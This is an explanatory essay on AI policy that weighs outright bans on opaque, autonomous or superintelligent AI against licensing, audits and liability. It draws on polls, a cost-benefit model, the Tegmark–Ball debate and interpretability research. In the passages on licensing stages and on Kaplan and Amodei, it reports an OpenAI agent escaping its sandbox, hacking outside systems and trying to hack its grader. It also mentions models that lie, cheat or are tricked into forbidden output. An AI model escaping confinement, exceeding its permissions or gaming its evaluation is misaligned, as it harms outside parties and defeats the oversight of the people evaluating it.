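# Banning Opaque, Autonomous or Dangerously Capable AI, Compared with Risk-Based Licensing

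## Bans, licences and risk tiers: the basic ideas

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by banning some kinds outright, or by allowing it on conditions that tighten as the danger rises. People who favour a ban mostly want to outlaw systems whose workings nobody can follow, systems that act without a person's decision, and systems capable enough to escape human control. People who favour risk-based regulation would instead sort AI into tiers, leave the lower tiers largely alone, and keep the heaviest requirements, such as a licence or an outside audit, for the top. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known tiered law, though its top tier is a list of bans.

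Bans and licensing overlap. A licence is permission that a developer must obtain before acting, so a licence requirement bans each covered activity until an authority approves it. A moratorium, or pause, is a ban that ends on a set date or once stated conditions hold, and its supporters often expect a licensing system to follow. The remaining disagreement is about whether a developer should ever be able to get approval, and who must prove what first.

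### What developers build, and why they cannot read it

Nearly all the AI at issue runs on neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. A training program then gives the network a passage with the next token hidden, measures how wrong the prediction was, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts each weight in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model on sample answers and scored tasks so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests.

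The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explains in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that engineers design how a system learns, not how it behaves, and that what it learns is extremely complex and opaque. It is opaque even to developers with full access to the model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of AI models, points out that a finished model's weights sit in what amounts to a single computer file. The developer can print every number in that file, but one weight rarely stands for a fact or a rule. Behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, so nobody can tell from the printout whether the model would lie to a user or help with a weapon. Developers find that out mainly by running the model and watching it, which they can do only in the situations they thought to try.

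A model on its own only produces output. It becomes an agent when a developer wraps it in a program that gives it a goal and tools, such as a web browser or an email account, carries out each step the model proposes, and returns the result so the model can propose the next. The same model can be used in a chatbot or an agent. Autonomy therefore depends partly on the surrounding software and the permissions someone has granted, which matters for any attempt to ban it.

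Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication. For an ordinary language model a rule of thumb is close enough:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. The network needs about two operations per weight to process each token, and the training program needs about four more to work out the adjustments. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company can calculate this figure before training starts, which is much of why it appeals to lawmakers. But training compute is a rough guide to a model's capability. *Certified Safe* put the growth of training compute at more than fourfold a year since 2017 and judged that algorithms had improved about as quickly, so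 the same number of operations produces a more capable model over time.

### From liability to a permanent ban

The legal instruments run from mild to strict roughly as follows.

| Instrument | What a developer may do by default | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Build and sell; pay if harm follows | The injured person must prove the case in court |
| Disclosure | Build and sell, while publishing set information | The authority must show that information is missing or false |
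| Audit | Build and sell, while an outside examiner checks | The developer must satisfy the examiner; the authority must prove a breach before it punishes |
| Licence | Nothing, until the authority agrees | The developer must show that the conditions hold |
| Moratorium | Nothing, until the date or condition arrives | Whoever wants the pause lifted must show that the condition holds; a date needs no proof |
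| Permanent ban | Nothing | No showing of safety helps; the authority must prove only that the forbidden thing happened |

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, divide AI rules into those that prevent harm and those that respond to it. Liability does some of both, since the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful in advance. Curl and Rozenshtein consider prevention most valuable when harm cannot be undone or happens too fast for a later remedy. But prevention requires predicting the harm, which is hard for a technology with so many applications, and rules based on predictions can easily be too broad. Waiting lets lawmakers learn from what goes wrong, but people are harmed in the meantime.

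Under the ordinary law of negligence, an injured person has to show that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Strict liability drops the first requirement. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's dynamite and a neighbour's pet tiger, where the neighbour pays for the damage even after taking reasonable precautions. Its author, the law professor Weil, would treat frontier AI (general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability) in much the same way. The victim would still have to show that the AI caused the harm, and the developer holds most of the evidence. The AI Liability Directive, which the EU proposed in 2022 and scrapped in 2025, would have eased part of this problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) says the directive would have given people suing over a high-risk system a right to its documentation. If the provider refused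 a disclosure order, the court would have presumed a breach of duty, though the provider could have tried to rebut that presumption. A legislature can therefore shift part of the burden of proof without banning or licensing anything.

Disclosure and audit rules let a developer release a model without asking permission. Guha and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, compare both with licensing and with registration, which is disclosure to the government instead of the public. In their classification, registration and licensing apply before a product reaches the market, while disclosure and audits do not, although they warn that the distinctions are less clear in real bills. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives in June 2026, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act. It would have required audits twice a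 year by licensed private firms, but gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release. Under such a scheme, an auditor can report a developer, which may then be fined, but nobody can block the release by refusing permission.

Under a licensing system, the developer must ask permission. *Certified Safe* describes a strong form called approval regulation, in which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator accepts experimental evidence that it is safe. The United States regulates drugs and aircraft this way. For a new drug, the maker submits its trial results and a team at the Food and Drug Administration takes six to ten months to decide. By contrast, *Certified Safe* observed in 2024 that any firm in the United States could legally train an AI model of any size under any circumstances. The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois have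 since passed transparency rules for the largest models, and Illinois added independent audits.

The stage at which a licence applies matters a good deal. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) considered requiring one for deployment, development, or both. They thought licensing only deployment might be too late, since models can be stolen before release and companies use them internally first. An incident in July 2026 supports their concern. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), an OpenAI agent under evaluation used two of the company's models, one of them an internal prototype, to break out of its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and into outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face. A licence for public release would not yet have applied to the prototype.

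Moratoriums are harder to classify than they appear in the table, because their length depends on the condition for lifting them. *S. 4214* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, would halt the construction of new data centres until lawmakers enact safeguards against the dangers of AI. The halt would be short if Congress acted within months, but would amount to a permanent ban if Congress never acted. In American politics, "moratorium" can also mean a pause on regulating AI rather than on AI itself. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues against a proposed ten-year moratorium of this kind, which would have suspended state regulation of AI.

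*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) catalogues AI laws with separate codes for absolute bans, conditional bans, moratoriums and restrictions. Only an absolute ban makes evidence of safety completely irrelevant. An authority enforcing one must show that a system falls within the ban's definition, not that it is dangerous. A developer with a lot of money at stake will contest whether the definition applies.

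*Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI should bear the burden of proof by presenting evidence, before building or deploying it, that their activities keep risk below an acceptable threshold. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar position through the precautionary principle, the rule in international environmental law that scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay when the threatened damage is serious or irreversible. It reasons that the party creating a risk usually holds most of the information about it. But the article concedes that this reading of the principle lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, holding that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof. A legislature that wants developers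 to bear the burden should therefore say so in the statute.

Risk tiers set which of these instruments applies to which systems. A single law can ban one group of systems, require approval for a second, require disclosure for a third and place no requirements on the rest. People then argue mostly about which group a system belongs in.

### Four things a ban can target

A ban on a use forbids one application and leaves the technology legal. The usual example is social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their conduct and treats them accordingly. Curl and Rozenshtein report that some American cities have banned facial recognition by government agencies; such a ban does not stop a shop there from using the software. A ban on a property forbids systems that have a certain characteristic, such as opacity or autonomy, whatever their purpose. A ban on a capability forbids systems that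 can do a particular thing, such as help design a weapon, whether or not anybody has asked them to. This kind of ban depends on capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do the dangerous thing. A ban on an activity forbids a step in production, such as a training run above a certain size.

The choice changes who breaks the law. One fear, for example, is that AI will help somebody make a biological weapon. Suppose a small company trains a modest neural network on virus genomes to design vaccines, and the network is also good at suggesting mutations that would make a virus spread faster. Suppose a large company also trains a general chatbot with thousands of times as much compute, after removing the dangerous biology from its training data.

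A ban on using AI to make biological weapons applies to a person who misuses one of the models, but not to either company. A ban on AI that nobody can interpret stops both companies, as well as the hospital that uses a neural network to read X-rays. If the law instead forbids models that can help design a weapon, the vaccine company is breaking the law and the chatbot is legal, provided that the filtering worked and somebody runs the tests. A ban on very large training runs makes the chatbot illegal but leaves the vaccine model legal.

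That last result is a serious objection to activity bans, and Guha and colleagues raise a version of it about real proposals. They argue that restricting large open models may do little to keep weapons knowledge from spreading if an adversary can use a smaller model or a proprietary one. Yet according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), rules for frontier AI generally target compute and the biggest companies to keep the burden narrow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) grants that targeting capabilities would be more direct. But developers and governments often learn of a capability only after training, or even after release, whereas only a few companies can attempt a frontier training run, and then only once or twice a year.

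Any such rule needs a trigger, the measurable fact that brings a system under it, and somebody has to set the threshold. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) states that a low threshold disrupts safe work, while a high one lets danger through.

### The debate so far

In the 2010s, critics of opaque AI focused on COMPAS, a program that judges across the United States used to estimate defendants' risk of reoffending. They objected to bias in its scores and to defendants' inability to inspect how it produced them. In 2023 the debate turned to general-purpose models. An open letter, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), called on laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the US Senate that they supported some form of licensing or approval. In October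 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on AI that exceeds human abilities in nearly all domains. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills that year and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. Rival federal bills followed in 2026. The data-centre moratorium came in March, and the FRONTIER Act and Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, which concerns testing before deployment, came in July. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which combines a permanent ban, a pause and a federal review of models.

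## The argument for prohibition and when it beats case-by-case approval

The best-known call for a ban is the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". It has more than 71,000 signatures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denying that it was a ban and describing it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". The proposed prohibition is a moratorium, since it would end once its conditions were met. It is unclear how long it would last, because the statement does not specify who would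 judge whether a consensus exists or how much buy-in counts as strong.

Its supporters give their reasons in several places, and the reasons fit together into one argument:

1. The worst outcome of building superintelligence is irreversible.
2. Nobody can yet verify that such a system is safe.
3. A government reviewer therefore cannot tell a safe system from a dangerous one.
4. Competition stops developers from holding back on their own.

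So, the argument concludes, governments should forbid superintelligence at least until somebody can verify its safety.

### How well the premises hold up

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defended the first premise in a late-2025 debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. The transcript appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Tegmark said that people learned to manage fire and cars by fixing their mistakes, which works only if someone survives the mistake. About three million Americans would survive even the worst nuclear war, according to calculations he cited, but losing control of superintelligence might leave no survivors.

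Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how AI could escape human control, draw a similar line. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that humanity would probably survive AI-driven wars, engineered pandemics and economic upheaval, but they do not expect it to recover from AI that can permanently disempower people. This comparison addresses only severity. To estimate likelihood, they rely on expert opinion, including a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These are informed guesses, and nobody has a track record in forecasting this kind of event.

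On verification, the former UK defence secretary Des Browne compares superintelligent AI with the first atomic test in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne points out that AI scientists have no such calculation and are warning that they see no way to control a system more intelligent than its makers. Scher and colleagues add that users can still trick current models into producing forbidden output, and that the models sometimes lie or cheat on tasks despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. These failures suggest that developers have not solved easier versions of the problem, though they don't prove that verification is impossible.

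The argument is weakest when it moves from that point to the reviewer. Scher and colleagues seem right that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". But a reviewer who cannot tell safe systems from dangerous ones could refuse every application, and licensing would then forbid as much as a ban. Anyone who prefers the ban must therefore think that real reviewers would approve some systems they did not understand, perhaps because a company pressed them hard or because the systems passed tests that missed the danger.

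Competition is easier to document. Scher and colleagues describe AI companies as stuck in a collective action problem, and mention Elon Musk's suggestion that the race would go on without him. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to slow development. Critics replied that the industry could in theory stop the work itself. Companies do sometimes pause on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused model training after its agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Fudan University's summary, Anthropic thinks a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving much for safety.

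Even if all of this is true, only part of it favours a ban over a licence. Irreversible harm is a reason to act beforehand instead of waiting for lawsuits, and competition is a reason to make the rules binding, but a compulsory licence does both. The case for a ban therefore depends on the need for protection against a reviewer's mistakes, which a licence cannot provide.

If the argument for a ban is that nobody can verify safety yet, the ban should end when somebody can. Sanders and Casar propose to outlaw superintelligence permanently, which requires the further claim that verification will never be good enough, or that people should refuse superintelligence even if it is safe. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent, unilateral ban but supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps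 lasting years, may be necessary.

### What the polls asked

The statement makes public buy-in a condition, so its supporters often cite polls. The Future of Life Institute released one alongside it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results of this online poll of 2,000 US adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025 with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" refers to systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that many researchers think such AI could arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI, and that proponents see enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

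Of those respondents, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. About 16% were content with development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 5% chose "as quickly as possible". Tegmark has said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure matches the share who did not choose the fastest option, which includes people who were unsure and people content with ordinary commercial development.

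The same survey had separate questions on several approaches to advanced AI. Slow, heavily regulated development was supported by 73% of respondents, and an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe by 64%. At least 37% must therefore have supported both, and the results don't show which of the two they would choose.

A later poll, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), did make people choose. The institute recruited 1,007 likely US voters from opt-in web panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, and the margin of error was 4.2 points.

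| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban in these questions would have stopped any system more powerful than today's until research proved it safe, which is much broader than a ban on superintelligence. The standards option required companies to build in guardrails that prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. Most people would probably choose standards described that way. But supporters of a ban dispute that anyone can build such guardrails, and the question was worded as if they could.

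The institute also asked whether companies should refrain from building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 82% agreed. That position is as close to a strict licence as it is to the October statement. Together, the two polls show strong support for making developers prove safety first, but not that voters prefer a ban to a licence with the same requirement.

### A model of the choice

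To compare prohibition with case-by-case approval, suppose a developer asks to build one system. Let *p* be the chance that the system is catastrophic, *L* the loss from building a catastrophic system, and *B* the benefit from building a safe one. Let *a* be the chance that a review rejects a safe system, and *b* the chance that it approves a catastrophic one.

Under a ban nothing happens, which counts as zero. Under a licence, the expected loss is *p* × *b* × *L*, because the system must be dangerous and also get through. The expected benefit is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*) × *B*, because it must be safe and also get through. The ban is better when the loss is larger:

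p·b·L > (1 − p)(1 − a)·B

Rearranging gives the number of times larger than the benefit the loss has to be:

L/B > [(1 − p)/p] × [(1 − a)/b]

The first bracket is the odds that the system is safe. The second measures how much more likely the review is to pass a safe system than a dangerous one. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities. In every row, the review rejects one safe system in ten (*a* = 0.1).

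| Chance the system is catastrophic (*p*) | Chance the review passes a dangerous system (*b*) | A ban wins if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 19 × *B* |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 34 × *B* |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 342 × *B* |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 16 × *B* |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 18,000 × *B* |

In the first row, the review passes nine in ten systems whether they are safe or dangerous. Because it doesn't distinguish between them, the second bracket equals one and the threshold depends only on the odds. Supporters of a ban believe we are in this situation. If the review instead catches half the dangerous systems, the threshold rises to 34, and if it catches 19 out of 20, to 342. Better testing therefore weakens the case for a ban even when the danger stays the same.

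The risk of approving a dangerous system also grows with the number of applications. This matters where a single failure would be irreversible, because the regulator then has to stop every dangerous system. Suppose ten developers apply, each system has a 5% chance of being catastrophically dangerous, and the review passes half of the dangerous systems. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous system gets through is about 22%.

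In the model, a banned system never gets built, but a developer in another country may build it anyway. If there is an even chance of that, the ban prevents only half the expected loss, and the threshold in the second row doubles from 34 to 68. The benefits are also lost for good in the model, whereas a moratorium only delays them. If a tenth of *B* is lost to the delay, the threshold falls from 34 to about 3.4. But a moratorium may also only delay the catastrophe, unless people use the time to make systems safer or reviews better.

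### Tegmark and Ball on who must prove what

Ball's first objection in The Cognitive Revolution debate was that a law against superintelligence would have to define it, and the definition would probably cover systems people want. He imagined a future "GPT-7" that solves the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up several sciences, and codes and reasons about law better than any human. A statute might well classify that model as superintelligent, but Ball did not see why it would be dangerous. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the same objection to the Sanders–Casar bill, arguing that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

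Tegmark said that the law need not define superintelligence. It could list the outcomes that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make bioweapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to satisfy independent experts that their systems will not cause them. Tegmark's example was thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. A regulator that requires trials before a drug is sold doesn't need to foresee that particular defect. Tegmark would sort AI into classes, with light requirements for a translation program and very heavy ones for the most powerful systems.

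Tegmark, the most prominent advocate of the ban, described a licensing regime when pressed on how to write it, and agreed when Ball pointed this out. He expected it to work as a ban for now, because no company could yet make a convincing safety case for superintelligence, and he thought waiting 20 years would be fine.

Ball then argued against the licence. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about parts, for instance that the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard, rather than for proof that a plane will never crash. Ball doubted that anyone could write an equivalent list for a system that does nearly everything. Tegmark replied that nuclear operators must calculate the risk of a meltdown and show that it falls below a fixed limit before they start to build. But engineers can do that calculation because they understand how the parts of a reactor fail, and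 nobody understands a neural network that well.

Ball and Tegmark are much closer on this point than they sound, because both think that nobody can currently specify what would prove a superintelligent system safe. They disagree about what should happen until someone can. Ball concludes that a regulator would have nothing sensible to enforce, while Tegmark concludes that nobody should build the system.

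Ball preferred to let development continue, partly because a regulator with such broad powers would come under pressure from every industry that AI threatens, and Ball expected it to end up blocking systems because they eliminated jobs. Ball also argued that early rules are hard to change. In Ball's view, the US Food and Drug Administration built its trials around large groups of similar patients, and those trials are now poorly suited to treatments tailored to one person. Ball favoured liability, standards that grow out of experience over a decade or more, and safeguards at physical choke points such as the companies that synthesise DNA. Ball conceded that lawsuits are no use against the largest disasters, since damages would exceed anything a company could pay, but wanted a clear account of how such a disaster would happen before regulating to prevent it. Ball had not found such an account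 for extinction, but had found one for cyberattacks and biological weapons once models learned to reason step by step, and went on to support a targeted California law.

When the host asked Ball for his probability of doom, he said 0.01%. He later said he had made the number up on the spot because he doesn't consider the concept serious. The number should carry little weight, and it concerns the whole future of AI rather than a single application. It is in the last row of the table to show how far apart the two sides are. For someone who believes it, a ban makes sense only if the potential loss is at least 18,000 times the benefit. Tegmark's estimate, which assumed that AI never gets anything like a drug regulator, was far higher.

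Ball argued that somebody has to build at least large parts of a superintelligence, and test them in confinement, to find out whether it is safe. This is Ball's most awkward point for supporters of a ban, because a ban would either prevent that research or leave it to one officially approved group, which would then hold a dangerous monopoly. Scher and colleagues want alignment research to have years of success behind it before the restrictions end, and researchers could do some of that work on existing models. But Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest problems to appear only in far more capable systems. If they are right, success on today's models may never be convincing enough, and the moratorium could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

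### What a ban would give up

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, thinks supporters of a ban have the balance of risks and benefits backwards. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, he argues that a system able to design a deadly virus could also design the vaccine, perhaps even a universal one. AI might also help against asteroids, climate change or famine. If it does, the benefit in the model includes a lower risk of other catastrophes, which any assessment of AI's dangers should include. Kaplan also notes that cars kill over a million people a year and that self-driving vehicles could cut the cost of accidents by 80 to 90%.

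The road example does not help much, because a ban on superintelligence would not stop self-driving cars. Tegmark supports them, and Scher and colleagues would explicitly exempt them. Kaplan answers that no test separates ordinary research from research that leads to superintelligence, so an effective ban would have to stop both. Medicine is a harder case for a ban. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would forgo some beneficial AI, and that might include a general system that could transform biology.

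How much that matters depends on the size of the benefit. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, again for illustration, that an advanced system could prevent half of those deaths for ten years, saving 300 million people. Killing everyone alive, about eight billion people, would be a loss roughly 27 times as large. With a 5% chance of catastrophe and a review that misses half the dangerous systems, the loss would have to be more than 34 times the benefit for prohibition to win, so the licence wins. Anyone who also counts the generations that would never be born will get the opposite answer. The economist Charles Jones modelled this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He found that the extinction risk worth accepting depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off. The acceptable risk rises considerably if AI also lengthens lives, because the benefit,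 like the loss, is then measured in lives.

Kaplan also disputes the danger, arguing that computers have no goals beyond those people give them. Kaplan cites the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told its system to attempt advanced exploitation, and the system did so, finished its task and reported the results. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, finds the same incident alarming. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) stresses that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Both descriptions can be true, but Kaplan's point is less reassuring than it seems, because an agent that pursues an assigned goal by means nobody wanted can do enormous damage without any goals of its own.

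### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei's proposal lies between a ban and business as usual. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei calls for "pacing", or giving companies enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm it, while training continues. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Amodei thinks researchers can learn more from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with other governments.

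Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turns this into principles for a law and calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build it. This is a fair criticism of the model above. If licence conditions cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 1%, the loss would have to exceed 178 times the benefit instead of 34. A supporter of the ban would ask how anyone could confirm this reduction.

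Amodei would let the government block a company from releasing a model, or even from training and using it internally, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. This is a veto rather than a licence, because the company could proceed unless the government acted. Under a second principle, a company that develops a significantly more capable model could not use it to build better ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this delay as an experiment.

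Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, does not want Amodei to set the pace. Karpf agrees that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and asks why the industry should police itself.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports most of the proposed rules but thinks they are far too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland also calculates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of training its next model would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These estimates are very uncertain, but they fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Lifland expects decisions to block a model to rest on contested judgement,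 because the science of risk assessment is immature, but would still trust the government more than the companies to make them. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Work would resume, slowly, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

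## Banning systems nobody can interpret

A legislature could ban AI systems whose workings nobody can follow, on the ground that nobody can verify they are safe. The statute would need to define "interpretable", and researchers have never agreed on a definition. Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers offered "myriad notions" of what makes a model interpretable, while many treated the meaning as obvious. Lipton sorted these notions into two groups. Some require transparency, meaning that a person can understand the model itself. Others accept a post hoc explanation, an account given after the output that may not match how the model produced it.

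Researchers still use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. In their 2021 survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues complain that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa. A court that had to apply either term without a legal definition would get little help from the research literature.

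Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. Because this depends on the audience, they proposed testing it on people. The most convincing test has experts use the system in their real work. A less demanding test gives ordinary people a simplified task. The least demanding involves no people and measures a stand-in, such as the number of rules in the model. An inspector would probably prefer to count rules, since that is quick and hard to dispute, but the count shows that a model is interpretable only if earlier experiments found that people can follow models of that size.

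### Five definitions a statute could use

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. The narrowest definition of interpretability requires that a loan officer be able to work out the decision by hand from an applicant's file in a few minutes. A weaker definition requires only that each part of the model have a plain meaning. For example, a points system with 200 entries might add 12 points for a steady job and subtract 30 for a missed payment. Nobody could hold all 200 entries in mind, but an official could check any one of them.

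A post hoc explanation describes the model from outside without changing it. One common method makes many slight changes to the applicant's details, records how the decision changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have a more ambitious aim, to map the internal calculations that led to an output. A language model can also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and an official can read them.

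| Definition | What an inspector would measure | What passes today |
|---|---|---|
| Simple enough to follow by hand | Whether trained staff reach the model's output themselves within a time limit | Short rule lists and small decision trees |
| Readable parts | Whether every input and weight has a stated meaning | Points systems and regression formulas with sensible inputs |
| Post hoc explanation | How often the explanation correctly predicts what the model does in new cases | Almost anything, unless the law sets a minimum score |
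| Mapped mechanism | How much of the output the map accounts for, and whether changing a mapped part has the predicted effect | Fragments of some language models, but no complete frontier model |
| Readable written reasoning | Whether people can understand the text, and whether altering it alters the answer | Most reasoning models on the first point, few reliably on the second |

A law that listed approved techniques instead of measuring interpretability would permit some opaque models and forbid some clear ones. Lipton doubted the common assumption that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. Nobody can follow a linear formula with thousands of obscure inputs. Conversely, Rane (2025) notes in *Position: AI's growing due process problem* that a single-layer neural network is mathematically equivalent to a regression formula, which people can read fairly easily.

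### Rudin's argument and the medical reply

The case for a strict definition is most persuasive for decisions about individuals. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that criminal justice, healthcare and similar fields should build interpretable models from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes (models whose workings users cannot follow).

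Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin compares it with a short rule list that an algorithm derived from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, the list is about as accurate as COMPAS.

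*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) gives accuracy figures for a similar comparison using records from the same county. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. The extra information COMPAS used seems not to have made it more accurate. Both methods were wrong about a third of the time, so a readable model can still be a poor one. But a defendant can see that the rule list counts against young men simply for being young men, and a lawyer can challenge that in court.

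Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes must sometimes be false. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. If a simplified explanation agreed with the black box 90% of the time, 1,000 of 10,000 defendants would receive an explanation that implies a different result from the one they got. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it inferred from a simplified formula that COMPAS scores depended on race. COMPAS appeared to treat age in a way that the formula could not represent.

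Rudin considered two rules. One would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would only require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurately interpretable methods do the same job. The first rule is a conditional ban, but a company selling a black box has no reason to look hard for an interpretable model that would trigger it. The reporting rule would force the company to look, though a regulator would still have to check that it made a serious attempt.

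Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium for mood disorders for decades without understanding the mechanism. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) draws on such cases to argue that where knowledge of causes is patchy, as it often is in medicine, showing that a treatment works can matter more than explaining how. Requiring interpretability could then lead to more deaths if the more accurate system is the opaque one.

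London's argument is convincing for a system with one job and a measurable result. A hospital can test an X-ray reader on thousands of patients and count the tumours it misses. The argument is less convincing for a general model whose future uses nobody can list, since no test would cover them. It also doesn't help the defendant much, because a test shows how well a system does on average, and the defendant wants to know whether it made a mistake in their own case.

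Even in medicine, a system's accuracy on a test set is different from its benefit to patients. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) points out that the benefit depends on how doctors and patients interpret the system's output. Doctors may ignore a black box they distrust, or follow it when they shouldn't, so a less accurate system that they understand could do more good. Hospitals could settle this for each product by comparing doctors who use one system with doctors who use the other.

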